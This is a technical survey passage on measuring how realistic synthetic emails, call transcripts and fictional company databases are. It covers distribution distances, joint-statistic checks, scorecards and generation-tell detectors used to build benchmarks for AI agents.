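In a statistical comparison, the evaluator measures the same property, such as message length or reply delay, in the synthetic corpus and in a reference corpus, and checks how much the results differ. This shows a builder what to fix more directly than a judge's verdict does, and it works on whole mailboxes and networks too large for anyone to read. But it covers only the properties the evaluator chose to measure.

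### Preparing both corpora

As with classifiers, the evaluator has to clean both corpora in the same way, and removing duplicates alone can change the figures a great deal. Shay, Davidson and Grinberg (2024), in *EnronSR*, treated Enron messages with the same sender, recipients, subject and text as duplicates. They removed 266,286 messages and kept 234,485. More than half were copies, partly because an internal email can be stored in the sender's mailbox and in each recipient's. A synthetic corpus that stores each message once will look very different from Enron until the evaluator removes Enron's copies.

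The evaluator should count the duplicates before removing them, since an agent searching a real mailbox would encounter them too. Near-duplicates, such as form letters with different names, require a measure of overlap. A common one splits each message into overlapping runs of, say, five words and computes

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of runs that two messages share divided by the number that occur in either. The evaluator can then compare the share of messages in each corpus that have a near-twin, for example one with J above 0.8.

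Quoted text needs to be counted separately, because most mail programs copy the original message below a reply unless the writer deletes it. Kooti, Aiello and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload*, cut each Yahoo Mail message at phrases such as "On Thursday … wrote". This method misses quotations when people write their answers between the lines of the original. Emails from a generator that never quotes will seem short compared with real emails that include quotations, and may seem long compared with real emails whose quotations have been removed.

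### Length and vocabulary

Kooti and colleagues studied pairs of Yahoo Mail users who had each replied to the other at least five times. Half of the replies had fewer than 43 words, and the most common length was five words, but some very long replies raised the mean to 153. A generator that wrote about 150 words every time could match that mean but would produce almost no replies of typical length. The evaluator should therefore compare whole distributions, not just averages.

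A corpus set in recent years need not match Enron in message length or variety, because AI help can change how people write email. In *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), participants' replies were about 1.77 times as long when an AI system drafted the whole message, and they were more similar to each other in meaning.

For word frequencies, the evaluator ranks words from most to least common. In ordinary text, frequency falls roughly in proportion to 1/rank, a pattern called Zipf's law. Vocabulary growth is the number of different words V in the first n words of a corpus, which approximately follows Heaps' law:

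V(n) = K·n^β.

For English, the Heaps' law exponent β is often around 0.5, so four times as much text contains about twice as many different words. In company mail, new names, project codes and typing errors keep adding words. If a generator reuses the same names and phrases, its vocabulary growth curve will flatten too early, even if each message has a normal vocabulary. Because vocabulary size depends on text length, the evaluator has to compare equal amounts of text.

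### Working hours, reply delays and threads

Working hours are easy to measure as the share of messages sent in each hour of the week. Kooti and colleagues found more activity by day and on workdays. They also found that messages that arrived at night or on weekends got slower replies, and that those that arrived in the morning got longer replies than those that arrived later in the day.

People also tend to send several messages in quick succession and then none for hours. If the gaps between one person's messages have mean μ and standard deviation σ, a standard measure of burstiness is

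B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ).

B is −1 for evenly spaced messages, 0 for messages sent at random at a constant rate, and close to 1 for extreme bursts. Nights and weekends alone make B positive, so the evaluator should also compute it within working hours.

Reply delays vary even more than lengths. In the Yahoo data the most common delay was two minutes, the median was 47 minutes, and more than 90% of replies came within a day. A few very late replies raised the mean to 1,157 minutes, or about 19 hours. The usual random-arrival model assumes that people reply at random at a constant rate, which would make the mean only 1.44 times the median. Here it is about 25 times the median, so a simulator that draws its delays from that model would get them badly wrong.

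Most messages get no reply. Shay and colleagues found replies to 8,085 (11%) of the 74,382 messages in the cleaned Enron data that were addressed to the 150 main employees. Whether and when a reply comes is partly predictable. In *Characterizing and Predicting Enterprise Email Reply Behavior*, Yang, Dumais and colleagues (2017) predicted both in the Avocado collection from the message's content, metadata and timing, and from earlier contact between sender and recipient.

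Thread depth is the number of messages in a conversation. Yahoo threads had a median depth of two, as in Enron, and a mean of 3.76. Half of the Yahoo threads ended within 3.5 hours, and 22% lasted longer than a day. Replies usually came faster as a thread went on, except for the last one, which was much slower.

### Who writes to whom, and links between documents

To study who writes to whom, the evaluator turns the mail into a network. In *Network Analysis with the Enron Email Corpus* (2014), each employee is a node, and the link between two employees has a weight equal to the number of emails between them. Three measures are common:

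- **Degree** is the number of people someone exchanges mail with. The evaluator can count senders and recipients separately.
- **Reciprocity** is the share of links on which both people have written to each other.
- **Clustering** is how often two contacts of the same person are also in contact: C = 3 × (triangles) / (connected groups of three).

Real organizations differ widely on these measures. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007) reports clustering of 0.25 for a Spanish university, counting a link only between people who had written to each other. *Tomography of random social networks* reports 0.074 for Cornell by the same definition, and 0.019 when one-way links also count. The definition of a link therefore changed the Cornell figure by a factor of about four. Some studies also require a minimum number of messages per link, which was five for a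 map of 151 Enron executives in *A survey of statistical network models* (2009).

The shape of the degree distribution varies too. At the Spanish university, the share of people with more than k contacts fell exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 for every nine additional contacts. *Statistical Network Topology for Crisis Informetrics* (2015) instead found a power law on each of 131 days of email, with a few people writing to very many others. The busiest senders tended to be the same people from one day to the next. A simulator that picked new busy senders each day would match the daily distributions but fail to reproduce this persistence.

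References between documents include attachments, ticket numbers, web links and mentions of earlier messages. Published figures for real companies are scarce. *An Email Attachment is Worth a Thousand Words, or Is It?* (2017) built a network from the attachments that Enron employees shared and found it denser and more clustered than the ordinary email network. One file sent to ten people connects all ten, which may explain the difference. For a synthetic corpus, an evaluator could measure how many documents refer to another, how old the referenced documents are, and how many references point to something that doesn't exist.

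### Distances for a single measure

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance compares two distributions of one number. If F(x) is the share of messages with a value of at most x, then

D = max over x of |F_R(x) − F_S(x)|,

where R is the reference corpus and S the synthetic one. If 50% of real replies and 20% of synthetic ones have at most 43 words, D is at least 0.30. Like a classifier's accuracy, D gives a lower bound on the total variation distance.

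The size of that bound depends heavily on the measure. *To Burst or Not to Burst* (Sasse, Sarioglu Kayi and colleagues, 2024) compared real passages with text from LLaMA and from Vicuna, a version of LLaMA tuned for chat. For Vicuna, the average D was 0.86 for the predictability of each text, but only 0.21 for one kind of fluctuation in that predictability. For LLaMA, the averages were 0.47 and 0.39. Both models are old, but an evaluator who had used only the second measure would have ranked them in the wrong order.

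D does not measure how the property relates to any other, and it is insensitive to rare extremes. Adding one thread of 1,000 messages to 30,000 ordinary threads hardly changes D, although that thread may be the one that confuses an agent.

For categories, such as the type of question in a message, evaluators often use the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = (P + Q)/2.

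KL(P‖M), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum of P·log(P/M) over all categories. With base-2 logarithms, JS runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no category in common.

### Distances for whole texts

To compare texts by meaning, the evaluator first converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that similar texts get similar lists. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then uses a similarity function k, which is near 1 for close embeddings and near 0 for distant ones:

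MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are random real texts, and y and y′ are random synthetic ones. The result is above 0 if texts are on average more similar to others in their own corpus than to texts in the other corpus. The result depends on the embedding and on how quickly k falls with distance, so a poor choice of either can hide a real difference.

Nearest-neighbor tests avoid choosing k. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, mix the two samples, find the m nearest neighbors of each real text, and count how many of these are also real. With n₁ real texts among n in total, the expected count if the two sources are the same is

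m·n₁(n₁ − 1)/(n − 1).

If 500 real and 500 synthetic emails come from the same distribution, about 250 of the real emails should have another real email as their nearest neighbor. A count of 350 would mean that many real emails differ from what the generator usually produces. Like a classifier test, this test assumes that the texts are independent, so replies in the same thread and copies of the same announcement could make one real mailbox fail the test when compared with another. Sampling one message per thread and removing duplicates reduces this problem.

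Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Two-Sample Test of Text Generation Similarity*, compare how predictable the two collections are:

1. Split each collection into two parts.
2. Train one small language model on the first parts of both.
3. For every document in the second parts, compute the average of −log(probability) per word, an estimate of its entropy.
4. Divide the difference between the two collections' means by its standard error, as in an ordinary comparison of two averages.
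5. Repeat with new splits (ten in the paper's simulations) and combine the p-values.

With 100 news articles per group, one version of this test detected a difference in topic in 90% to 99.9% of trials. MMD detected it in 25% to 71%, and a classifier test in 10% to 23%, though that classifier was basic and probably much weaker than those evaluators use now. With 500 articles per group, the same version of this test gave false alarms in 8% to 10% of comparisons within one topic, above the intended 5%. Two more cautious ways of combining the p-values kept false alarms at about 3% to 5% and still detected every difference at that sample size.

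The formula tests only whether the two collections have the same mean entropy, although the paper presents it as a test of whether the same process generated both. Synthetic emails about office parties would pass if they were, on average, as predictable as real emails about gas contracts.

MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021, sorts the embeddings of all the texts into clusters. It records the share of real texts (P) and of synthetic texts (Q) in each cluster, and compares both with mixtures R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for λ between 0 and 1. Each mixture gives one point on a divergence curve:

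horizontal: exp(−c·KL(Q‖R))

vertical: exp(−c·KL(P‖R))

The constant c is usually 5, and the logarithms are natural. The horizontal value is low if generated texts are rare in the mixture, and the vertical value is low if real texts are rare in the mixture. MAUVE is the area under the curve, and it equals 1 if P and Q are the same.

If a real mailbox is 20% junk and a synthetic one has no junk but otherwise the same mix, the total variation distance is 0.20 and MAUVE is about 0.75. If the synthetic mailbox is 20% junk and the real one has none, MAUVE is again about 0.75. MAUVE's divergence curve distinguishes the two errors, running from (0.33, 1) to (1, 0) in the first case and from (0, 1) to (1, 0.33) in the second. An evaluator should therefore look at the curve as well as the score.

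MAUVE misses differences within a cluster, such as wrong dates in otherwise typical emails. Its value also changes with the embedding model, the number of clusters and the sample size, so scores are comparable only if all three are the same. None of the four methods uses information about when a message was sent, who received it or what it answered, unless the evaluator adds that information to the text or the embedding.

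### A mailbox that matches on every separate measure

A generator could write perfect Enron emails but time the replies badly. For example, it might give each reply the delay of a randomly chosen real reply to a message that arrived in the same hour of the week. The synthetic mailbox would then match the real one on length and hour of day, but the delay would depend on nothing about the message except when it arrived.

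Suppose that in both mailboxes, half of the answered messages are short and half are long, and half of all replies come within an hour. In the real mailbox, people answer 70% of the short messages within an hour but only 30% of the long ones. In the synthetic mailbox, both shares are 50%. These figures are invented, but longer messages also generally took longer to answer in the Yahoo data.

| Statistic | Real | Synthetic | Result |
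|---|---|---|---|
| Message length and hour sent | Same distribution | Same distribution | Pass |
| Replies within an hour | 50% | 50% | Pass |
| MMD, nearest neighbors, entropy and MAUVE on message text | No difference | No difference | Pass |
| Degree, reciprocity and clustering | Same network | Same network | Pass |
| Short messages answered within an hour | 70% | 50% | Fail |
| Correlation between a long message and a slow reply | 0.40 | 0 | Fail |
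| Information about the delay from the message's length | 0.12 bits | 0 bits | Fail |

Only statistics that combine a message with its reply reveal the problem, for the same reason that only some classifiers could detect shuffled columns in a table. The distance between the joint distributions of length and delay is 0.20, so a judge who knew both values could correctly tell whether a single reply was real or synthetic 60% of the time. The flaw would matter in a test where an agent must decide whom to follow up with, because the lack of a reply in this mailbox gives the agent no information.

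If the generator also shuffled the texts of the replies, the corpus would still pass every text-distance test in the table, because the collection of messages would be the same. To detect this, the evaluator would have to embed each message together with its reply.

A shuffling test can check for a link between message length and reply delay. The evaluator randomly shuffles the delays among messages that arrived in the same hour and recomputes the correlation. In the real mailbox it drops from 0.40 to about 0, while in the synthetic one it barely changes. Shuffling within the same hour matters because short messages and quick replies might both be more common at midday without one affecting the other.

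Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, found a similar problem in synthetic counseling conversations. They measured how much the counselor's latest turn reveals about the patient's next emotional state, beyond what the patient's current state already reveals:

I(X_t; Y_{t+1} | Y_t),

where X_t is the counselor's emotion or strategy, such as asking a question, and Y is the patient's level of distress. To correct for chance and for the usual course of a session, they subtracted the average value after shuffling counselor turns among moments with the same patient state and in the same fifth of the conversation.

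Some synthetic conversations began and ended much like real ones. In one synthetic corpus, 95.3% of conversations began with the patient in a negative emotional state, compared with 95.2% of the real peer-support chats, and 78% ended positively, compared with 67%. But in all eight synthetic corpora, the counselor's emotion was significantly less informative about the patient's next state than it was in the real chats.

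The researchers then explicitly asked GPT-4o for the missing features. The share of positive endings rose from 53% to 58%, closer to the real 67%. The information from the counselor's strategy rose only from 0.007 to 0.013 bits, compared with 0.039 in the real chats. Three newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, closed less than 15% of the gap. Office mail is less emotional than counseling, so the gap may differ in size there, but a generator that plans a thread as a whole could make the same error.

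### Human and machine replies to the same emails

*EnronSR* allows a direct comparison because it pairs human and machine replies to the same messages. In May 2022, Shay and colleagues created Gmail accounts for the 150 Enron employees, sent those accounts a sample of the employees' old mail, and recorded the short answers that Google's Smart Reply suggested. The dataset has 34,626 received messages.

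People had replied to 27.1% of these messages, and Smart Reply offered suggestions for 24.5%. The rates are close, partly because the researchers deliberately included many answered messages, but the two sets of messages were largely different. Smart Reply made suggestions for only 36% of the messages that people had answered, and 60% of its suggestions were for messages that nobody had answered. Overall, 9.8% of messages had both a reply and a suggestion, compared with the 6.6% expected if replies and suggestions were unrelated. An evaluator who compared only the overall rates would have missed nearly all of this mismatch.

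For messages with both suggestions and a human reply, the suggestions averaged 3.2 words and the first sentence of the human reply averaged 10.1. About 81% of the suggestions were positive in tone, and human replies were negative twice as often as the suggestions. For example, one employee wrote that they did not want to be named in an article, and one of the suggestions was "Looks good to me."

The researchers also had GPT-3 write replies. The first sentences of these replies averaged 9.5 words, close to the 9.8 of the human replies to the same emails. But the average similarity between GPT-3's replies and the human ones was only 0.31 on a scale where identical texts score 1, compared with 0.25 for the best of the Smart Reply suggestions. It is hard to say how low 0.31 is, because two employees answering the same email would also write different things, and the Enron corpus rarely has two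 independent replies to compare. GPT-3 also saw only the message, not the sender's history or the facts needed for a correct answer.

These systems are obsolete, so the results don't show how well current models imitate office mail. The design is still useful because giving a new generator the same messages tests whether it leaves messages unanswered when no reply is needed.

### Customer calls compared on 17 measures

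In *Why Synthetic Isn't Real Yet* (2025), published in 2026 as *Mirage*, Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar compared real and synthetic transcripts of calls to customer service centers. They gave GPT-4.1-mini structured information about each real call, such as a summary, the order of topics and a completed quality form. Using five generation methods, the model wrote synthetic versions of 200 calls from this information, 50 in each of four languages.

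Nine of the 17 measures classify single turns of a call, for example by sentiment, type of question or hesitation. The other eight describe the whole call, for example how the customer's emotions changed from start to end. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assigned the labels, and its agreement with two human annotators was substantial. The researchers then compared how often each label occurred in the real and synthetic calls.

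The largest differences suggest that the synthetic calls were too tidy. Interruptions and similar disruptions occurred in 15% to 30% of real turns but 1% to 6% of synthetic ones. Formal language made up 15% to 20% of real turns and 40% to 50% of synthetic ones. Nearly 90% of the synthetic calls received one of the two highest coherence scores, compared with 50% to 60% of the real calls.

The researchers also tested whether the transcripts were useful for automated quality assurance, in which a model answers yes-or-no questions such as whether the employee verified the customer's name. An optimizer searched for the best prompt using either real or synthetic transcripts, with the same questions and answers. They then tested the prompts on 4,184 questions about 756 other calls. They measured performance with macro-F1, which averages scores for "yes" and "no" answers and penalizes both missed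 cases and false alarms. Averaged over four models, macro-F1 was 0.664 for prompts from real transcripts and 0.598 for prompts from the best synthetic ones. The gap was larger in the other languages than in English. The results suggest that the unrealistic features matter in practice, but they don't show which of them lowered the score.

### Sample size, repeated testing and the choice of reference

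Devanathan and colleagues count a measure as matching if the p-value is above 0.05. The English results for one of their methods, which rewrites a draft transcript section by section, show what is wrong with that rule:

| Measure | Unit | JS divergence | p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Turn | 0.001 | 0.001 | Different |
| Type of question | Turn | 0.003 | Below 0.001 | Different |
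| Course of the customer's emotions | Call | 0.162 | 0.381 | Matching |
| Course of the employee's emotions | Call | 0.169 | 0.065 | Matching |

The measures with the smallest differences fail and those with much larger differences pass. Each call contains many turns, so the turn-level tests have far more data and can detect trivial differences. The call-level tests have only 50 synthetic calls spread across 64 possible emotional courses. With so few calls per category, even two real samples would have a JS divergence well above 0. The 0.162 may therefore be largely noise, or it may reflect a serious defect, and the p-value of 0.381 is not enough to tell which.

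The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test has the same property. At the usual 5% level, D has to exceed about

1.36 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes. With 100,000 messages on each side, a difference of 0.6 percentage points is significant. With 50 on each side, the difference has to reach 27 points. It is better to state a tolerable distance in advance and run an equivalence test, and to report the distance next to the real-versus-real baseline.

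Testing many measures also produces failures by chance. If two corpora were identical and the evaluator ran 17 independent tests at the 5% level, at least one test would fail 58% of the time. Gong and colleagues used Holm's correction to guard against this. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Applied to all 17 English results for the section-by-section method, the correction reduces the failures from 14 to 10.

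But such a correction also makes it easier for a flawed corpus to pass. An evaluator who wants to certify a corpus can instead require that every measure pass its own equivalence test at the 5% level. The risk of wrongly certifying a corpus that exceeds the tolerance on any measure is then at most 5%, even without a correction. However, a good corpus will often fail unless the samples are large.

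Agreement between a synthetic corpus and a real one means less if the builder used the same statistics as targets. A simulator that draws its delays from the Enron distribution will match that distribution. The evaluator should keep some measures secret from the builder, especially measures of how messages relate to one another.

Organizations differ, so closely matching one company can be a mistake. For example, a synthetic hospital with Enron's working hours would have almost no mail from the night shift. If data from several real organizations is available, the evaluator can check whether the synthetic one falls within their range, although a range as wide as 0.07 to 0.25 for clustering rules out very little.

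## Checks used when no matching real corpus exists

A synthetic corpus for an invented company, such as a fictional insurer, has no real counterpart to compare it with. Comparing the insurer's emails with Enron's would partly measure the difference between an insurer in 2026 and an energy trader in 2001. Evaluators can still check whether the corpus follows regularities found in many real organizations, whether it contains known signs of generation, and whether its documents agree with each other.

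This problem predates language models. In *Bridging the Gap* (2013), Glasser and Lindauer described generating synthetic data for research on insider threats, such as employees who steal or sabotage, because suitable real data was so hard to obtain. They also had to discuss what realism would mean for this data. Their work produced the CERT dataset. Papers with Code's *Insider Threat Test Dataset* (2020) names the US defense research agency DARPA as the sponsor and describes both the ordinary activity and the malicious users as synthetic. Researchers still use the dataset, although the experts in the Chimera study rated it unrealistic.

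In *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues inserted activity based on fictional stories of misconduct into records of real users. Because the background is real, only the inserted activity needs a realism check. But this requires an organization that lets researchers use records of its staff, and most builders of synthetic companies don't have one.

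### A scorecard for fictional companies

Gruenbaum and colleagues published an unusually detailed set of checks in September 2026. Their generator, Era by Eon, uses an industry, a company size, a business model, a list of business applications and a random seed to produce a company's staff, customers, deals, tickets, calls and messages as one connected set of records. The researchers argue that distance-based tests don't apply because there are no paired real records, so they score each generated company against target figures. Most targets come from published statistics or the operational data of Eon, the company behind the benchmark. Some are estimates, which the researchers label.

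The scorecard has five parts, which the researchers call axes:

| Axis | What it checks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | The distribution of each field on its own | Urgent tickets are as common as routine ones |
| Joint | Whether related fields rise and fall together | A customer's renewal risk has nothing to do with its open tickets |
| Temporal | Working hours, weekends, quarter ends, and causes before effects | A call about a deal takes place before the deal opens |
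| Structural | How unevenly activity is spread across customers | Every account has the same number of tickets |
| Content | Vocabulary growth, and whether the text on a record concerns one issue | A ticket's subject reports a permissions failure and its body discusses a scheduled export |

The scorecard scores each axis from 0 to 100, skips any check for which a company has too little data, and reports what share of the checks it ran. An early version checked working hours with as few as 16 timestamps, too few for a reliable result. If 80% of a company's events fall within business hours, the share measured in a sample of 16 has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so a realistic company could easily show 65%.

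A separate detector program searches every record for known signs that it was generated. For example, a generator that runs out of surnames may produce customers called Dunn, Dunn2 and Dunn3. Other signs include timestamps that advance in identical steps and a filler sentence that appears in hundreds of records. The detector reports the share of records with at least one sign.

Gruenbaum and colleagues built both instruments first, then used them to improve the generator. Across 23 companies, the original generator's mean score was 61.8 and its lowest was 48.6. The detector flagged 55.2% of the records. They revised the generator in several passes, each time fixing what the instruments rated worst. They replaced evenly spread values with the target distributions, concentrated activity in fewer accounts, added a business calendar, linked related fields and replaced the numbered names. Five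 passes brought the mean score up to 97.0 and the lowest score up to 92.8, and the detector no longer found signs of generation in any record. With further revisions, the mean reached 98.6.

The researchers also corrected some flawed checks, including the one for working hours. They then rescored the original generator with the final scorecard, so the rise from 61.8 to 97.0 does not come from easier scoring.

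A further measure, used for the company's internal databases, is the size of the errors that database software makes when it estimates how many rows a query will return. Simple versions of this software assume that columns are unrelated. If 10% of tickets are urgent and 10% come from hospitals, they estimate that 1% are both, but if hospitals mostly file urgent tickets, the true share might be 6%. Real data causes many such errors, and data with independent columns causes few. An evaluator can compute the size of the errors from synthetic data alone, but needs real databases to know what size is normal.

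### Tuning a generator to its own tests

Era by Eon's improved scores show that the original generator had many of the faults that the instruments measure and that the revised one has few. The scores are much weaker evidence about other faults, because the builders used the same instruments to decide what to fix. An independent check would be stronger evidence.

To guard against overfitting, the researchers automatically score every change on a seed they never used during development, and reject the change if the scores fall. This catches changes that help only the companies the builders were looking at. But a new seed produces another company from the same generator, graded by the same scorecard. If every support agent in every company writes in the same voice, and no check measures voice, the tests will miss the fault on any seed. To find it, the evaluator needs checks that the builders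 have not seen, preferably written by someone else.

Two independent teams can also estimate how many tells both missed, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 20 tells in a corpus, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first team found two thirds of the second team's tells, so it probably found about two thirds of all the tells, which would make the total about 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain. The true number remaining is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the same obvious tells.

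Gruenbaum and colleagues also report no scores for real companies, so there is no baseline for comparison. A real company might score 85, because every company is unusual in some way. The synthetic companies' score of 97.0 would then mean that they are more typical than real ones. The detector has the same problem, because real records can look synthetic too. Real companies number usernames when two employees share a name, and automatic notifications repeat the same sentence on hundreds of tickets. If the detector would flag 4% of a real company's records, a rate of zero would be a sign that a corpus is synthetic.

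Experts can also be wrong about which features indicate that data is synthetic. Voigt, Freiling and Hargreaves (2025), in *A metrics-based look at disk images*, compared staged computer disks used to train forensic investigators with disks from ordinary use. They expected system clock changes to indicate deliberate tampering with the time, which some staged cases require. But on Windows 10 machines, the real disks had a median of 15 clock changes without any tampering, while the two groups of staged disks had medians of 8.5 and 4. A detector that treated clock changes as suspicious would have flagged the real machines more often than the staged ones.

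The targets can also be wrong. Gruenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong target pulls the generator toward a wrong distribution, so the score rises as realism falls. Outside researchers can't easily check the targets that come from Eon's own data. Gruenbaum and colleagues also concede that a stronger detector might separate their text from human writing, because the generator fills in templates. The content axis might not reveal this, since a template with enough names and product terms to insert can produce a growing vocabulary and stay on one subject.

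### Stylized facts in SynthCorp

An invented company has no original, but an evaluator can compare it with similar real organizations. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg et al., 2026) did this with seven synthetic businesses: a music store, a bank, a logistics company, an insurer and three versions of a coffee retailer. SynthCorp, which Google researchers released in November 2026, simulates business events on a calendar. For example, a day of sales adds rows to tables, and a new discount policy produces a memo.

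SynthCorp's simulated bank allows the closest comparison with real data, because it uses the database layout of a Czech bank whose records from 1993 to 1998 are public. SynthCorp simulated 200 clients for 120 days without access to the real bank's 1.06 million transactions.

| Measure | Real bank | Synthetic bank |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions on weekends | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| Amounts that are round hundreds | 24.7% | 22.7% |
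| Transactions per account in 30 days (median) | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Share of transactions from the busiest 20% of accounts | 37% | 29% |
| 99th percentile of amounts divided by the median | 21.6 | 15.8 |
| Daily account balances that add up | 100% | 92.3% |

The close match on weekends is weak evidence of realism. The real bank booked transactions about equally on all seven days, so a simulator that treated every day the same would also match, with about two-sevenths (28.6%) of its transactions falling on weekends.

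The two banks differed most in their mix of transaction codes, with total variation distances of 0.37 to 0.45, so someone who saw a single code could tell real from synthetic about 70% of the time. This is partly because SynthCorp wrote a codebook in the style of 2026, with routine card payments, while card withdrawals were rare at the real bank in the 1990s. The incorrect balances came from a fault in the simulation, which sometimes calculated salary payments from an outdated balance. An evaluator could have found this fault without any real data, because balances have to add up at every bank.

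Zhang and colleagues also tested five stylized facts on all seven businesses. The real figures come from the Czech bank, a Brazilian online marketplace, a music catalog and records of consumer-goods purchases.

| Stylized fact | Real data | Synthetic businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Daily activity on weekends relative to weekdays | 0.75 (marketplace), 1.03 (bank) | 0.99 to 1.17 |
| Share of activity from the top 20% of customers | 73% (consumer goods), 37% (bank) | 23% to 40% |
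| Prices with common endings, such as .99 | 85% (marketplace), 100% (music) | 100% for coffee and music |
| Totals and balances that add up | 100% (bank) | 92% at the bank, 100% elsewhere |
| 99th percentile of amounts divided by the median | 10.0 (marketplace), 21.6 (bank) | 2.7 to 16.9 |

SynthCorp did well on facts that follow from a price list or invoice arithmetic, but worse on patterns that emerge from many people's behavior. According to the researchers, weekly rhythms and the concentration of activity among some customers appeared when the business description specified them. Otherwise, the program drew daily counts from fixed ranges and picked customers at random. At the logistics company, the top 20% of customers accounted for 23% of activity, compared with the 20% expected if all customers were equally active.

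The real datasets also differ from one another. The synthetic insurer's top customers account for 37% of activity, the same as the bank's figure but about half the consumer-goods figure. An evaluator who picks the reference dataset after seeing the results could therefore make the same corpus pass or fail, so evaluators should pick it before the test.

A well-known regularity may also fail to hold for the relevant kind of record. Benford's law predicts that a share log₁₀(1 + 1/d) of amounts begins with the digit d, so about 30% begin with 1. Auditors use it to look for invented figures. In the SynthCorp comparison, the real bank's amounts deviated from the law by 0.024 on average, above the usual limit of 0.015. The synthetic amounts deviated by 0.012, so a test based on Benford's law would have accepted them and rejected the real ones. Zhang and colleagues checked the real data for such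 oddities before choosing their five facts.

Checks against the five facts also missed some obvious flaws, which the researchers report separately. At the largest coffee retailer, 82% to 100% of each day's receipts from the eighth day onward are stamped 06:00. At the insurer, all premium payments are stamped 11:00. In the music store, 260 of the 558 different track titles also appear in the real catalog, perhaps because the language model had memorized well-known songs. The synthetic catalog is also too complete, with the composer missing for only 2% of tracks, compared with 28% in the real catalog.

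### Does realism matter for the task?

Zhang and colleagues don't consider such differences very important for their purpose. Their tasks test whether an agent can find the right table among outdated copies, look up what a business term means and combine several sources. They argue that the values in the rows matter little for these tasks as long as the tables link correctly and the columns match their descriptions. In other tasks, the agent has to find a relationship deliberately built into the simulation, such as whether weekend discounts increased visits. They accept that distributions would matter more if people used the simulation to make business decisions, such as how to run a marketing campaign.

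The values in the data affect how hard a question is. Gruenbaum and colleagues give the example of a question about failed jobs that are in one region and have not been deleted. If nearly all failed jobs meet both of those conditions, an agent that checks only for failure gets the right answer. The researchers therefore run programs that each deliberately skip part of the work, and report any question that such a program answers correctly. They also add rows that meet all but one of the conditions. SynthCorp does a similar check on its combined questions by dropping one condition at a time and confirming that the answer changes.

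These safeguards support Zhang and colleagues' argument because they make questions demanding without copying a real distribution. But they may also make a careless agent fail more often than it would in practice. In a real company where near misses are rare, that agent might usually be right. The scores can show which agent is more careful, but they are a poor estimate of how often either would be right at work.

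The argument is much weaker for tests of an agent's conduct. A thousand receipts all stamped 06:00 don't change the answer to a question about total revenue, but they could lead the agent to conclude that the company is fake.

Göbel, Baier and Breitinger (2023) argue in *Data for Digital Forensics* that there is often no need to ask how realistic synthetic data is. Their simulators produce data for digital forensics, the examination of computers for evidence, by starting a real operating system, running real software and saving the traces, so the result is a valid record of a running machine. They prefer to ask how a synthetic dataset differs from a similar real one, and then decide which kind of data suits the task. Synthetic data can be better than real data for testing forensic tools, which requires known answers and unusual edge cases, and for teaching, where each student may need a different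 case.

This argument doesn't transfer well to company documents. A simulated disk contains traces left by real software, whereas no employee wrote the emails in a synthetic mailbox. Answering the question that Göbel and colleagues prefer also means comparing the corpus with real data.

They make an important exception for machine learning, where they want data extremely close to the real thing. How close depends on how easily people can check the results. If a program reassembles the fragments of a deleted photograph, an investigator can see at once whether it succeeded, so the training data need not be very realistic. If a program decides who wrote a text, the investigator can't easily tell whether it is right, so the data should be as realistic as possible. Tests of agent conduct are more like the authorship case, because a tester who sees an agent behave well in a fictional company can't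 quickly check whether it would do the same in a real one.

Voigt and colleagues offer a definition of realism that takes account of purpose. They describe a game in which a player receives a disk chosen at random from a real or a synthetic collection. The player may request any measurement on an agreed list, such as the number of logins, and then guesses which collection the disk came from. After ω correct guesses in n rounds, the player's advantage is

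α = |ω/n − ½|.

A player uses a list of measurements to guess whether a disk is real or synthetic. The synthetic disks count as realistic with respect to that list if even the best player's advantage over chance approaches 0 or stays below a small limit. When real and synthetic disks are equally likely, the best player's advantage approaches half the total variation distance between the distributions of the listed measurements for real and synthetic disks. The list depends on what the disks are for. In a training exercise, for example, the teacher may tell students to ignore signs that the computer was a virtual machine, and those signs are then removed from the list.

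Measurements by Voigt and colleagues, who did not run the game itself, suggest that a player could tell current staged disks from real ones by asking how long the system had been in use. The median time in use was 23 days for 25 public disks, 21 days for 37 disks from teaching collections, and 720 days for 11 real disks. But the real disks came from the researchers' own computers and are hardly typical. Firefox was present on 64% of them, although its worldwide share of desktop browsing is about 7%.

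For a synthetic company, the list should start with everything the agent can see through its tools. The evaluator can safely drop only features that cannot affect the result.

### Consistency between documents

Consistency checks need no real data, because they compare a corpus with itself or with the plan behind it. Flynt built OrgForge around such a plan. An ordinary program decides what happens in a simulated company, such as which system fails and who is on call, and records each event in a log. A language model only writes the documents about those events.

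Flynt compared the documents about ten incidents with the output of two simpler methods. In the parallel method, a model wrote each document separately from the same short brief. In the chained method, the model also received the documents it had already written.

| Score, from 0 to 1 | OrgForge | Chained | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on people, components and ticket numbers | 0.992 | 0.850 | 0.647 |
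| Fidelity to the recorded facts | 0.996 | 0.540 | 0.532 |

Fidelity is a weighted average:

0.35 × entities + 0.45 × entailment + 0.20 × numbers.

The entity score is the share of recorded people and identifiers that the text mentions. The entailment score is a model's assessment of whether the text implies the recorded facts. The number score is based on whether figures in the text are within 15% of the recorded values.

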